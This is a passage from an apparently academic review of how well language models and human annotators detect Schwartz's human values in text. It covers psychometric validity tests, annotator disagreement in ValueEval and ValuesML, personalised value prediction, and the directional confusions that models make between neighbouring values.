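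Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible, with a continuum between them. A model and an annotator who read the same argument with the same list of definitions are using fairly similar methods. Fine-tuning the model on annotators' labels makes the methods even more similar. This is the critics' best reason for treating a high F1 as closer to reliability than to validity.

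*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For a label to measure an author's held values by this definition, those values must influence what the author writes, and the writing must influence the label. The first condition fails for the crowdworkers who wrote arguments for both sides, and improving the model can't fix that.

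Jacobs and Wallach brought this way of thinking into machine learning in 2021. They argued that many computer systems assign numbers to things nobody can observe directly, and that these numbers can fail to match what they are meant to measure.

### Three value inventories

Schwartz developed his inventories over about 25 years, partly to fix faults found in testing. In the first, the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate abstract terms such as "equality" (for universalism) and "wealth" (for power). This assumes that they have put their values into words and can report them. The survey worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling.

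The Portrait Values Questionnaire replaced the abstract terms with short descriptions of people. Respondents say how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the original 40-item version, each portrait has two sentences. In one power item, "It is important to him to be rich" is followed by a sentence about wanting money and expensive things. The revised version has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each refined value. One conformity item is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone."

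Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain that respondents are asked to compare the person described with themselves because this keeps their attention on the one goal in the portrait. The reverse comparison might lead them to think about unrelated parts of their self-image.

Psychologists usually report the reliability of such scales with Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It shows how consistently people answer the items that belong to one value. For three items whose answers correlate at r on average, the standardised form is:

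alpha = 3r ÷ (1 + 2r)

An average correlation of 0.44 gives an alpha of 0.70, and one of 0.23 gives 0.47. For scales of only three items, Schwartz and Cieciuch accept any alpha above 0.60.

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) compares his inventories on reliability and on how often respondents' answers separate the ten basic values. The inventories include a 21-item version of the portraits made for the European Social Survey.

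| Inventory | Items | Average Cronbach's alpha for the ten basic values | Share of samples with all ten values distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 0.61 | 30% of 49 |
| Portrait questionnaire, short | 21 | 0.57 | 79% of 71 |
| Portrait questionnaire, original | 40 | 0.64 | 44% of 97 |
| Portrait questionnaire, revised | 57 | 0.77 | 80% of 90 |

The short version's 79 per cent is inflated, because all its samples had more than 1,000 people and came from relatively developed countries, and both conditions make values easier to tell apart.

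### How psychologists test the circle

Two statistical methods test whether answers to an inventory have the structure that Schwartz's theory predicts. One of them, multidimensional scaling, places each item as a point on a map, so that items with high correlations lie close together and those with low or negative correlations lie far apart. If the theory is right, the points form a rough circle with the values in the predicted order. Researchers then divide the map into regions and count a value as distinct when its items share a region with few or no items from other values.

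Confirmatory factor analysis is stricter. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which value, and assumes that a person's actual concern for that value, which is hidden, drives the answers. If two achievement items have loadings (correlations with that hidden concern) of 0.8 and 0.7, their answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the second item belongs to power instead, and achievement and power correlate at 0.5, the two answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. Fit indexes summarise how far the predicted correlations are from the real ones. One of the most common is the comparative fit index (CFI), with a customary minimum of 0.90. When the estimated correlation between two values is close to 1, the inventory doesn't distinguish them.

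Factor analysis revealed a problem with Schwartz's ten values, which had held up for years when researchers mapped survey answers. In the European Social Survey data, only hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security were clearly distinct. The estimated correlations between some neighbouring values were close to 1 or above it. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the estimates above it suggest that something is wrong with the model. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013), in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, found the same problem in the 40-item questionnaire and blamed items that were too varied. The items for power, for example, covered both being rich and giving orders, and a wish to be rich could also express achievement. They recommended splitting the ten values into 15 narrower ones.

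### What the revised inventories showed

In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues tested their 57-item inventory of the refined values. Their first model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.87 in the samples that used a six-point scale, which is below the usual minimum. They then dropped nine items and moved one about loyalty from dependability to caring. The CFI rose to 0.915 in those samples and to 0.892 in others that used an 11-point scale. These results are respectable, but the team chose the changes after seeing the data and tested them on the same answers, so part of the improvement was to be expected.

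The maps also deviated from the theory in places. Humility and interpersonal conformity shared a region in one of the two combined samples. Benevolence and universalism appeared in the reverse of the predicted order in all 15 national samples, with benevolence usually next to self-direction. Reliability varied widely between values, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.85 for tradition, but 0.49 for humility on the six-point scale and 0.38 on the 11-point scale.

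Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the revised questionnaire on new data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The average alpha for the 19 values was 0.70, and 15 of them passed the 0.60 threshold in at least 41 groups. The weakest scales were achievement (which passed in 27 groups), personal security (16) and humility (four). Humility's average alpha was 0.47. The researchers suggest that any measure of humility may be inherently unreliable, because the concept combines self-restraint with concern for others. This may partly explain why automatic detectors did so badly on humility in ValueEval'23. Extra training examples may not help much if the label covers things that don't belong together.

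The factor models again fitted some parts of the circle better than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the four larger groups of values separately because a single model would have had to account for the conflicts between opposite sides of the circle. The self-transcendence values were distinct almost everywhere. Before adjustment, the model for the three self-enhancement values (achievement, dominance and resources) fitted acceptably in only 22 of the 49 groups. The fit tended to be worse in less developed countries, and Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who face scarcity and danger make fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest.

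All 19 values appeared in the theorised order on the combined map. This is impressive, but the theory had changed since 2012, and the tested circle already had benevolence next to self-direction. The inventory also achieved only partial measurement invariance, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things across groups, but can't safely compare the groups' average scores.

The most thoroughly tested value inventories measure some values well and a few badly, and users can look up which are which. No comparable information exists for most value detectors.

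### The same tests applied to text

In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to apply the tests used on inventories to text labels. They point out that researchers had not validated earlier value detectors as measures of individual people. Other studies apply some of these tests, mostly for reliability.

| Test | What it requires of a value label | How far text labels have faced it |
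|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Repeated or independent labelling gives the same result | Often. Kiesel and colleagues report agreement between annotators, and Milkova and Rudnev report agreement between runs of a model |
| Internal structure | Scores for neighbouring values rise together, and scores for opposites diverge | Seldom. Ye and colleagues provide a map of the ten basic values but no factor model |
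| Measurement invariance | The same score means the same thing in each group | Very little. Good accuracy in a second language or genre would not settle it |
| Convergence | Scores agree with an independent measure of the same value | In part. Ye and colleagues compare their scores with a word list applied to the same blogs |
| Prediction | Scores are related to what people do | Barely. Ye and colleagues compare male and female authors |

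Even the first row needs a qualification. Agreement between annotators shows that people read one text in the same way, whereas Cronbach's alpha measures whether several signs of one person's values are consistent with each other. The equivalent for text would be to check whether different passages by the same author get similar scores.

### Generative psychometrics

Ye and colleagues call their method generative psychometrics. Its premise is that people's values affect what they notice and how they judge it. Two people who hear about plans for a new park may react differently, one thinking of the fun to be had there and the other of the cost. If a model can extract such reactions from a blog, it can treat them like answers to a questionnaire that the author never saw. The method has three steps:

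1. A program cuts the text into segments of up to 250 tokens, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turns each segment into a list of "perceptions". A perception is a short statement that reflects something the author values and makes sense on its own. In the researchers' example, a child writes about handing in some money, being praised by a teacher and hoping to do well on an exam. One of the resulting perceptions is "Desire to perform well on the next exam".
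2. A second model, ValueLlama, judges whether each perception is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The score is the probability of "supports" minus the probability of "opposes". With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, for example, the score is 0.85. An irrelevant or ambiguous perception gets no score.
3. The author's score for a value is the average over all the perceptions that received one. Scores of 0.85, 0.75 and −0.40 for achievement would give 0.40.

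ValueLlama is a version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned partly on data from 44 established psychological inventories. It can score texts for any value that a user names, including texts by people who are dead or unwilling to fill in a questionnaire.

The team first checked the two models. On 200 inventory items about values that were not in the training data, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0 per cent of the time and support or opposition 91.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 79.8 and 87.5 per cent. Unlike blog posts, though, inventory items are written by psychologists to express one value plainly. Four graduate students with training in psychology reviewed 88 perceptions from 20 blog segments. On average they judged that about 90 per cent were relevant to values and described the author accurately, so by their judgement roughly one in ten fell short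 before scoring began.

The main tests used 791 blogs. The first checked whether scores were stable, since a person's values should not change from one paragraph to the next. Of 48,888 scores for individual perceptions, 86.6 per cent had the same direction (for or against the value) as the author's average. Ye and colleagues consider this good evidence of stability.

The figure is much less impressive beside a simple baseline. The longer version of the paper (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the counts by value. Perceptions mostly supported nine of the ten basic values and mostly opposed conformity. A rule that ignored the text and assigned this profile to every blogger would match the direction of 84.5 per cent of the perceptions. Using each blogger's own averages therefore adds only about two percentage points. Even that gain is partly automatic, because each perception contributes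 to the average that the researchers compare it with. The result shows that bloggers have a lot in common, but it gives little evidence that the method can tell one from another, which is the purpose of measuring individuals.

To examine internal structure, the team mapped the ten values by multidimensional scaling. Values from the same larger group generally lay near one another, although conservation was further from the other three groups than the theory predicts. The team judged the map by its general appearance and reported no index of fit. There is reason for caution, because the inventories had produced good maps of the ten values for years even though factor analysis could not separate several of them.

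The map may also reflect what the model learned about values in training rather than anything about the bloggers. One perception can count toward several values. The wish to do well on an exam, for example, counts toward both achievement and self-direction. Scores for values with similar meanings will therefore tend to rise together, whatever the bloggers' priorities are. When Ye and colleagues apply the method to text written by language models, they suggest that ValueLlama learned in training how values are correlated, and that this makes its results more coherent. They see this as a strength, but if the scoring model has learned Schwartz's theory, a map that resembles the theory is weak evidence that the scores are right.

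The convergence test compared the scores with those from Ponizovskiy and colleagues' word list. Correlations between the two measures of the same value ranged from 0.0004 for power to 0.14 for achievement. With 791 blogs, a correlation below about 0.07 could plausibly be due to chance, and about half of the ten values are below that. Ye and colleagues concede that the correlations are "not strong" but argue that they mostly have the expected signs.

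The weakness is plainer under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, which require two measures of the same value to correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the other method's scores for different values. They add that this may seem too obvious to need stating. When the word list is compared with the new method, only benevolence and achievement clearly pass. The word list's score for power has a correlation of 0.13 with the new method's score for achievement and almost no correlation with its score for power. The word list's score for universalism correlates more strongly with the new method's score for stimulation (0.13) than with its score for universalism (0.03).

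The word list may explain much of the disagreement. In the child's diary, it counts "friendly" and "goal" as signs of the child's values, although both words describe a classmate. Cronbach and Meehl observed that when two measures that should agree do not, either measure or the concept itself may be at fault. Ye and colleagues did not have an inventory completed by the bloggers, which would have been a more informative comparison.

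The last test, of prediction, compared the scores of male and female bloggers. Earlier surveys had found that men on average give more weight to values such as power and achievement, and women to benevolence and universalism. The bloggers' scores differed in the same directions. Cronbach and Meehl accept group differences as one kind of evidence, and a failure to find them would have counted against the method. But the test did not check whether the scores predict behaviour, and a program could reproduce the difference by responding to the subjects that men and women tend to write about. Ye and colleagues cite self-report bias as a reason to avoid questionnaires, but avoiding that bias does not show that scores from text can predict what people do.

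Both of the main models are now old, and a current one would probably extract better perceptions. But the problem with the stability figure would remain, and the questionnaire answers would still be missing.

### Which tests apply to expressed values

Defenders of value detection can accept most of this criticism and still say that it doesn't apply to their work. Inventories measure how important values are to people, while most detectors label the values that a text expresses. Some of the tests therefore matter less for detectors. An argument can appeal to fairness even if its author never behaves fairly, so the author's conduct has no bearing on whether the label is correct. Internal consistency is also less relevant, because an editorial that appeals to security in one paragraph has done so whether or not the other paragraphs do.

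Expressed values don't have to follow Schwartz's circle either. The circle describes people's priorities, and people who rank security high tend to rank stimulation low. But a speech about police powers might appeal to safety and to freedom in consecutive sentences, because the speaker has to address the conflict between them. If many texts are like this, even a perfectly accurate detector would often find opposing values together, and its results would look wrong when compared with the circle.

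Defenders of value labels could add that psychologists often neglect validity tests too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that, as a result, the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. This is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't make untested labels more trustworthy.

The defence works against some of the tests but not all. A detector of expressed values still has to distinguish an appeal to tradition from a mention of churches. Its labels need measurement invariance if someone wants to compare newspapers in two countries. It would also benefit from a check other than more labelling. For example, if an argument appeals to tradition, people who rank tradition high on a values questionnaire should find it more persuasive than a similar argument without the appeal. Researchers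 could run that experiment with existing questionnaires, and it would test the annotators' labels as well as the model's.

Anyone who uses value labels to profile a person needs the full set of tests. Ye and colleagues accept this, since they set out to measure individuals and chose psychologists' standards to do it. Developers also need these tests if their AI system would read an overseer's messages to infer what the overseer cares about.

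## The case that no single right label exists

Perspectivists argue that people can find different values in the same text without anyone making a mistake. Optimists, who score models against annotators, and critics, who distrust the annotators, both usually assume that a text has one correct value label. On the perspectivist view, a system could predict how readers would divide over a text, as well as how one person would read it.

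*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument from the ValueEval'23 data that a multi-party political system is good because it would bring new ideas to the fore. One annotator linked the argument to universalism, and another linked it to achievement and personal security. The argument is compatible with both readings. The researchers suggest that more parties might give everyone an equal opportunity, which fits the first, or might solve problems better and so make citizens more secure, which fits the second.

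### From error to perspective

For a long time, most researchers working with labelled text treated disagreement between annotators as error. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a statistical method that assumes each item has one hidden true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. Kiesel and colleagues used a later, similar program to merge their crowdworkers' answers. Such a program tends to give a low reliability score to an annotator who regularly notices something the others miss.

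Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works and describe a gradual move away from the assumption that each text has a single right label. Newer models predict each annotator's label separately, or the share of readers who would choose each label. Xu and Jurgens also explain that disagreement can arise from ambiguous text, from tasks with vague instructions or too many fine distinctions, and from differences in annotators' backgrounds, moral outlooks or care.

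Some of these causes are systematic and others are random. A model can learn a reader's habit of seeing humility in every post about the limits of human knowledge, but it can't learn a slip made at the end of a tiring session. Perspectivism is useful only if a good part of the disagreement is systematic. We can't tell whether it is from an agreement statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't separate systematic disagreement from random error.

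### How far annotators agree

Annotator agreement (alpha) fell from 0.49 for the 2022 argument dataset to 0.41 for the 4,780 arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added in 2023. They used the same procedure, and 13 of the 27 original annotators returned, so some of the new sources were probably harder to label. One of the researchers, an expert on human values, then reviewed 727 arguments on which crowdworkers had disagreed, so the "consensus" labels for those arguments depend heavily on one person's reading.

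The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated *ValuesML* from May 2023 to April 2024 and recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values. They labelled 74,231 sentences in nine languages, drawn from 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos. Ordinary news rarely expresses values, so the leader of each language team picked articles that seemed likely to do so.

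The annotators studied a guide to the 19 refined values and practised on flashcards at four levels of difficulty, each with a sentence and several candidate values. They then all labelled the same political speech, a 2022 address by Ursula von der Leyen, and discussed the results within their teams. Throughout the project, the team leaders met weekly to decide difficult cases and added their decisions to the guide.

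Scharfbillig and colleagues report an alpha of 0.546 for the ten basic values and 0.486 for the 19 refined ones, both below the usual threshold of 0.667.

| Language | Annotators | Alpha, ten basic values | Alpha, 19 refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
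| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

Merging the 19 values into ten raises alpha by just 0.06, so most of the disagreement isn't about fine distinctions such as personal versus societal security. In one case, two annotators highlighted nearly the same passage about finding more qualified drivers to take children to school, but one labelled it universalism (concern) and the other societal security. These labels belong to different basic values and different larger groups.

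The differences in agreement between languages are hard to interpret. The two largest teams agreed least, perhaps because small teams develop shared habits more easily, but the four Dutch annotators agreed only slightly more. Each team also read different articles.

These figures probably overstate agreement on the whole task. Annotators first had to decide which passages expressed a value, but Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated alpha only for pairs of highlighted passages that shared at least half their words. If one annotator marked a sentence and the other didn't, the disagreement didn't count.

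### How *ValuesML* arrived at one label

When two annotators highlighted the same passage and gave it the same labels, the team accepted the result automatically. Passages the annotators left unmarked counted as expressing no value. A curator, who was also a values researcher, decided the remaining cases by consulting the guide, earlier rulings and the decisions of the weekly meetings. Curators could choose one of the labels, change where the passage began or ended, or discard the label. They passed the hardest cases to the project meetings. Fifteen of the 21 curators were also annotators, but a different curator always checked their work.

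To compare labels across languages, project staff also translated the highlighted passages into English, grouped those with similar wording and had the team leaders discuss any group with conflicting labels. All this should make the labels more consistent than the alphas indicate. But Scharfbillig and colleagues report no test of whether two curators would have settled the same dispute the same way, so the reliability of the final labels is unknown. About 12 per cent of the texts had only one annotator.

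Consistent labels could still be invalid, so the team checked validity in two ways. It first looked at which values occurred in the same sentence, expecting neighbours on Schwartz's circle to appear together more often than opposites. As predicted, some opposites rarely appeared together. Conformity and stimulation did so at only 0.27 times the rate expected from their overall frequencies. But tradition and conformity, which are neighbours, had a ratio of only 0.33, lower than the 0.73 for tradition and self-direction, which are on opposite sides of the circle. The guide may be responsible, because it told annotators to prefer one dominant value per sentence, which would make them choose between values with similar meanings. Tradition and hedonism appeared together 2.41 times as often as expected, apparently because of passages about festivals and national celebrations.

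For the other check, the team used a model trained on the dataset to label party manifestos from seven countries. Ecological parties scored highest on nature, conservative parties on tradition and liberal parties on self-direction. Scharfbillig and colleagues call this tentative support, which seems right, since a program that detected only topics would also give ecological parties a high score on nature because they write about the environment. They propose a more demanding test, comparing the labels with surveys of people's values, but have not yet done it.

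### Predicting one reader at a time

Epstein and colleagues set out to preserve individual interpretations, whereas *ValuesML* sought a common one. They collected posts from the feeds of 281 American users of X and used GPT-4o to find posts likely to express the rarer values. In the main study, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts, producing 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. Participants first practiced on four posts and then had to get at least two of four test posts right. To save time, they started with broad groups of values and opened only the groups they saw in a post. Two people who opened different groups could therefore differ on several values at once.

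Some participants explained their ratings. One post warned that a powerful solar storm was about to reach the earth. One participant saw concern for others in it because the author was sharing useful information, while another thought of the northern lights and the beauty of the earth. Another post was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One person saw gratitude to those who had helped him, and another saw a story about his success. These participants understood the posts but attended to different things in them.

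Fine-tuning had raised GPT-4o's average correlation with individual readers from 0.165 to 0.294, compared with 0.201 between two readers. The correlation between one person and the average of the other raters was 0.260. Epstein and colleagues then adapted the fine-tuned model's predictions to individual readers, using 25 questions about how each person reads posts:

1. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values. This gave 570 combinations of a post and a value, each with 51 ratings.
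2. The researchers subtracted the average rating from each combination, leaving only the amount by which each person differed from the group.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds sets of ratings that tend to rise and fall together. The first 25 of these patterns accounted for 86 per cent of the differences between people.
4. From each pattern they took the combination that contributed most to it and turned it into a question, such as how far a post about "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism.
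5. Everyone in the main study answered the 25 questions.
6. For each value, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. It received the fine-tuned model's scores for a post and one person's 25 answers, and predicted that person's rating from 0 to 6.

The 86 per cent figure makes the 25 questions look like a greater simplification than they are, because data from 51 people can contain at most 50 such patterns. The questions also leave out several values, including humility, which was among the values people disputed most. The forests still changed the predictions for humility the most, by an average of 0.77 points.

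With personalisation, the correlation rose to 0.334. Epstein and colleagues call their metric extremely conservative, and it can indeed understate agreement. If two people each give a post a single 1 and 18 zeros, but give the 1 to different values, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is slightly negative (−1/18). If both give every value a zero, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the analysis. The metric is therefore better for comparing methods than for measuring absolute agreement.

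The comparison supports perspectivism less than the total improvement suggests. Of the 0.169 gain over the original GPT-4o, 0.129 came from fine-tuning on average ratings, which taught the model a common reading. Personalisation added only 0.040. Some of that may come from extra training data rather than the 25 answers, because the forests also learned from ratings of about 3,000 posts, while the fine-tuning used 600. The researchers don't compare these forests with ones trained without the answers. The gain could also be smaller for a new user, because the researchers held back posts for testing rather than people, so the forests had already been trained on other ratings by the same participants.

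Nor does a model need to know anything about individuals to agree with them better than they agree with one another. Suppose every rating were a shared reading plus random error. If two people's ratings then correlated at r, each person's would correlate with the shared reading at √r:

√0.201 ≈ 0.45

Rank correlations on ratings that are mostly zeros won't follow this rule exactly, and the true ceiling may well be lower. But a model that perfectly captured the reading people share could plausibly score above 0.334. Beating other people on this measure is impressive, but it isn't evidence that readers have different perspectives.

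The participants' own values provide better evidence. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. The eight were dominance, resources, achievement, both kinds of self-direction, stimulation and both kinds of security. At the usual statistical threshold, chance would produce about one such result in 19. Some people may simply give high scores on every questionnaire, but that habit should affect all 19 values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Republicans were also more likely than other participants to see six of the values, including humility and nature.

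A personalised model of this kind could help an AI system judge how its overseer would interpret a draft speech. It would not measure the overseer's own values, because it predicts only which values a person sees in other people's words.

### Learning from a reader's other judgments

Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tried a different source of information about the reader. Five computer science students read 50 short comments from residents of a Dutch municipality about its energy policy. They labelled each comment's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (hence "SEAT"), as well as its values. Their agreement on values was almost no better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.0144, compared with 0.514 for topic.

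The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, predict which values each student would choose for a comment. With no information about the student, its average F1 was 0.217. When they gave it the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for that comment and nine similar ones, the average rose to about 0.35. The best result for any student was 0.444. Giving the model only one of the four kinds of label did not generally improve its predictions.

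The model evidently used something about the individual students, but the experiment is too small to establish how well the method works. The method also requires a person to have already labelled the comment whose values the model must predict, which would be a lot to ask of a user. The best result was for the student who knew the most about value theory. Dobrinoiu and colleagues think this student may have labelled more systematically, and they worry that personalised systems could work better for people with predictable habits than for others.

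The near-zero kappa is weak evidence of how much readers disagree in general, because the researchers had reminded the students that their judgments were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives, whereas *ValuesML* trained its annotators to agree. The two projects also differed in their texts and statistics, but the difference in instructions alone would be enough to produce very different levels of agreement.

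### How much of the disagreement is noise?

The usual reply to perspectivists is that people make mistakes, especially on a difficult task. Kiesel and colleagues found that their crowdworkers sometimes confused values despite having descriptions of them, and recommended training future annotators on the arguments that had caused the most disagreement. Xu and Jurgens also cite research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Someone who later changes their answer may have no stable perspective for a model to learn.

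If disagreement is noise, training, context and aggregation should reduce it. The evidence that they do is mixed:

- **Training** helps somewhat. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts' alpha was only about 0.10 higher than that of non-experts, and their own annotators still disagreed a good deal after months of meetings.
- **Context** should help too, because short texts often leave out what a reader needs. But *ValuesML* annotators could see the surrounding sentences, and their agreement remained moderate.
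- **Aggregation** clearly helps. In the data from Epstein and colleagues, individuals agreed better with an average of several people than with one other person, and larger groups gave better averages.

Perspectivists can answer that higher agreement doesn't always mean fewer errors. The *ValuesML* team revised or removed flashcards when it could find no clear answer, and taught annotators to choose the most directly expressed value when several were plausible. Such rules raise agreement partly by ruling out some reasonable answers. Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between annotators' own values and the labels they chose. Epstein and colleagues, whose participants had much less training, found links for eight values. Training may therefore have removed some of the individual differences that perspectivists want to study.

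Whether that is a loss depends on the purpose. A researcher comparing newspapers needs one rule for all of them, and can defend a convention if it is explicit. A developer who wants to predict how a particular user will react to a message gets little help from a convention the user has never learned.

Another approach is to predict whether readers will disagree about a text. Homayounirad and colleagues tested this on eight common values and the four ValueEval'23 annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. Predicting each annotator's labels and checking whether they differed did worse than random guessing, with an average F1 of at most 0.36 compared with 0.51. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to recognise disputed arguments directly, scored 0.80. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers balanced the data for the direct method with paraphrased arguments and could not do so for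 the other. Still, predicting that readers will disagree seems easier than predicting how each reader will label an argument. The researchers acknowledge that noise and subjectivity are hard to separate, so some of the flagged arguments may just be confusing.

Demographic categories also do not reliably separate differences in perspective from noise. According to Xu and Jurgens, traits such as gender and age help explain labels in some tasks but not others, and a group's average can be a poor guide to its members. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes an alternative that groups annotators by values inferred from their labelling.

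The most direct test would be to have the same people label the same posts again a month later. If people who disagreed gave the same answers again, they would have stable perspectives, but if each of them changed sides half the time, the disagreement would be mostly noise. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Dobrinoiu and colleagues report having people label the same text twice. Their results make it likely that some of the disagreement is systematic, particularly for values that readers hold themselves, but don't show how much.

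### What an accuracy score can prove

Both kinds of disagreement limit what we can conclude from a model's score against consensus labels. Suppose first that correct labels exist and annotators sometimes get them wrong. If a value is present in 100 of 1,000 texts, and each of three annotators is independently right 90 per cent of the time, their alpha would be about 0.39, close to the 0.41 for the arguments added in 2023.

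A majority of the three would be right about 97.2 per cent of the texts. The consensus would therefore include about 97 of the 100 true cases, along with about 25 false ones, or 122 labels in total. A model that marked exactly the 100 true cases would match 97 of those labels:

F1 = 2 × 97 ÷ (100 + 122) ≈ 0.87

This perfect model would lose 0.13 because it wouldn't reproduce the annotators' mistakes. A fourth annotator as good as the other three would score much lower, with an F1 of about 0.60. If the real ValueEval'23 labels followed the same pattern, the 0.69 that Zhu and colleagues achieved would be above a typical crowdworker's score but still well below a perfect model's.

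But real annotators probably share some mistakes. A model that learned the same mistakes would gain points for them and could outscore the perfect model.

Now suppose that no annotator is wrong. For a certain kind of text, 60 per cent of readers see an appeal to tradition and 40 per cent don't, and everyone would give the same answer if asked again. With three randomly chosen annotators, the majority will see tradition in about 65 per cent of these texts. The rest will be labelled "no tradition" only because of which annotators were chosen. A model that always predicts the more common reading will be marked wrong about a third of the time, and understanding the texts better could not improve its score. A model that predicted that 60 per cent of readers would see tradition would be exactly right, but F1 cannot measure that.

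## Which values models confuse, and whether the errors can be corrected

Disagreement among readers explains part of a model's low score, but models also mislabel texts on which readers agree. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of texts, but errors that are consistently in the same direction keep the totals wrong however much text the model labels.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the errors are small. GPT-4.1-mini identified the values in a text, and the larger GPT-4.1 judged whether the text encouraged or discouraged acting on each one. On 240 examples, their labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of about 0.62. Two people agreed with each other at 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 when the direction counted too. The models did worse than people, but not drastically worse. However,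 kappa doesn't show which labels were wrong.

Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2023), in *A Discussion on Open Issues Regarding Human Value Detection in Arguments*, examined the individual mistakes of a system they had entered in ValueEval'23. The system added wrong values more often than it missed right ones. One argument was that integration needs rules but doesn't mean giving up European values and culture. The system correctly found tradition but also added four values that were not in the consensus label, all of which count equally as errors in an F1 score. The team thought two of these were defensible, since rules are mentioned in the argument and integration has to do with equality. The other two, personal and societal security, had some connection with immigration in general but not with this argument.

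### Confusions between neighbouring values

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, a July 2026 paper by Chetvergov and colleagues, describes such mistakes in much more detail. The team gave 21 language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, and asked them to rank the three values each text expressed most clearly. One model often failed to give a usable answer, so the team analysed the other 20. Those models put the right value first 68.3 per cent of the time and included it among their three choices 89.2 per cent of the time. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, put the right value first for 85.9 per cent of the texts.

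An answer counts as "right" here if it matches the label that two other models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, agreed on. Both human annotators confirmed that label for only 61.1 per cent of the texts, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings. But doubtful labels can't explain most of the errors, because accuracy rose only to 70.6 per cent on the texts where both annotators had confirmed the label, and all the main confusions remained.

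The texts were also unusually clear. ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 texts they both labelled, and from that third the researchers chose the highest-scoring texts for each value. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary writing, which contains more borderline cases.

When a model's first guess was wrong, it was a neighbour of the right value on Schwartz's circle 50.9 per cent of the time. Shuffling each model's wrong labels among its errors at random would have given 24.4 per cent. Only 6.4 per cent of errors were opposite values. When the first guess was a neighbour, the right value was in second or third place 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent after other errors.

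Schwartz regarded the borders between neighbouring values as a matter of convenience, so confusing two neighbours is a smaller mistake than confusing values on opposite sides of his circle. But neighbours can belong to different larger groups. Security and power are next to each other, and models sometimes mistook protective control for a wish to dominate. A model making this mistake would read someone who wants a guard at the school gate as wanting power over others. In all, 55.5 per cent of the wrong first guesses fell in a different larger group from the right value.

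### Errors that run one way

Some confusions went almost entirely in one direction. To find out why, Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts on which at least half the models made the same mistake.

| Right value | Value the models chose | How often | Reverse error | What seems to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone becomes care for particular people |
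| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | The safety that a rule brings replaces the rule itself |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited practice becomes obedience |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Pleasure overshadows novelty |

The last row shows ordinary confusion between two similar values, with errors in both directions. The first row is more serious because the errors run mostly one way. A model would often classify a person who demands good schools for every child as someone who is kind to children, but it would rarely make the opposite mistake.

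To see why direction matters, take 100 texts about universalism and 100 about benevolence. At the rates in the table, 29.5 texts leave universalism and 2.9 enter it:

universalism = 100 − 29.5 + 2.9 = 73.4

benevolence = 100 + 29.5 − 2.9 = 126.6

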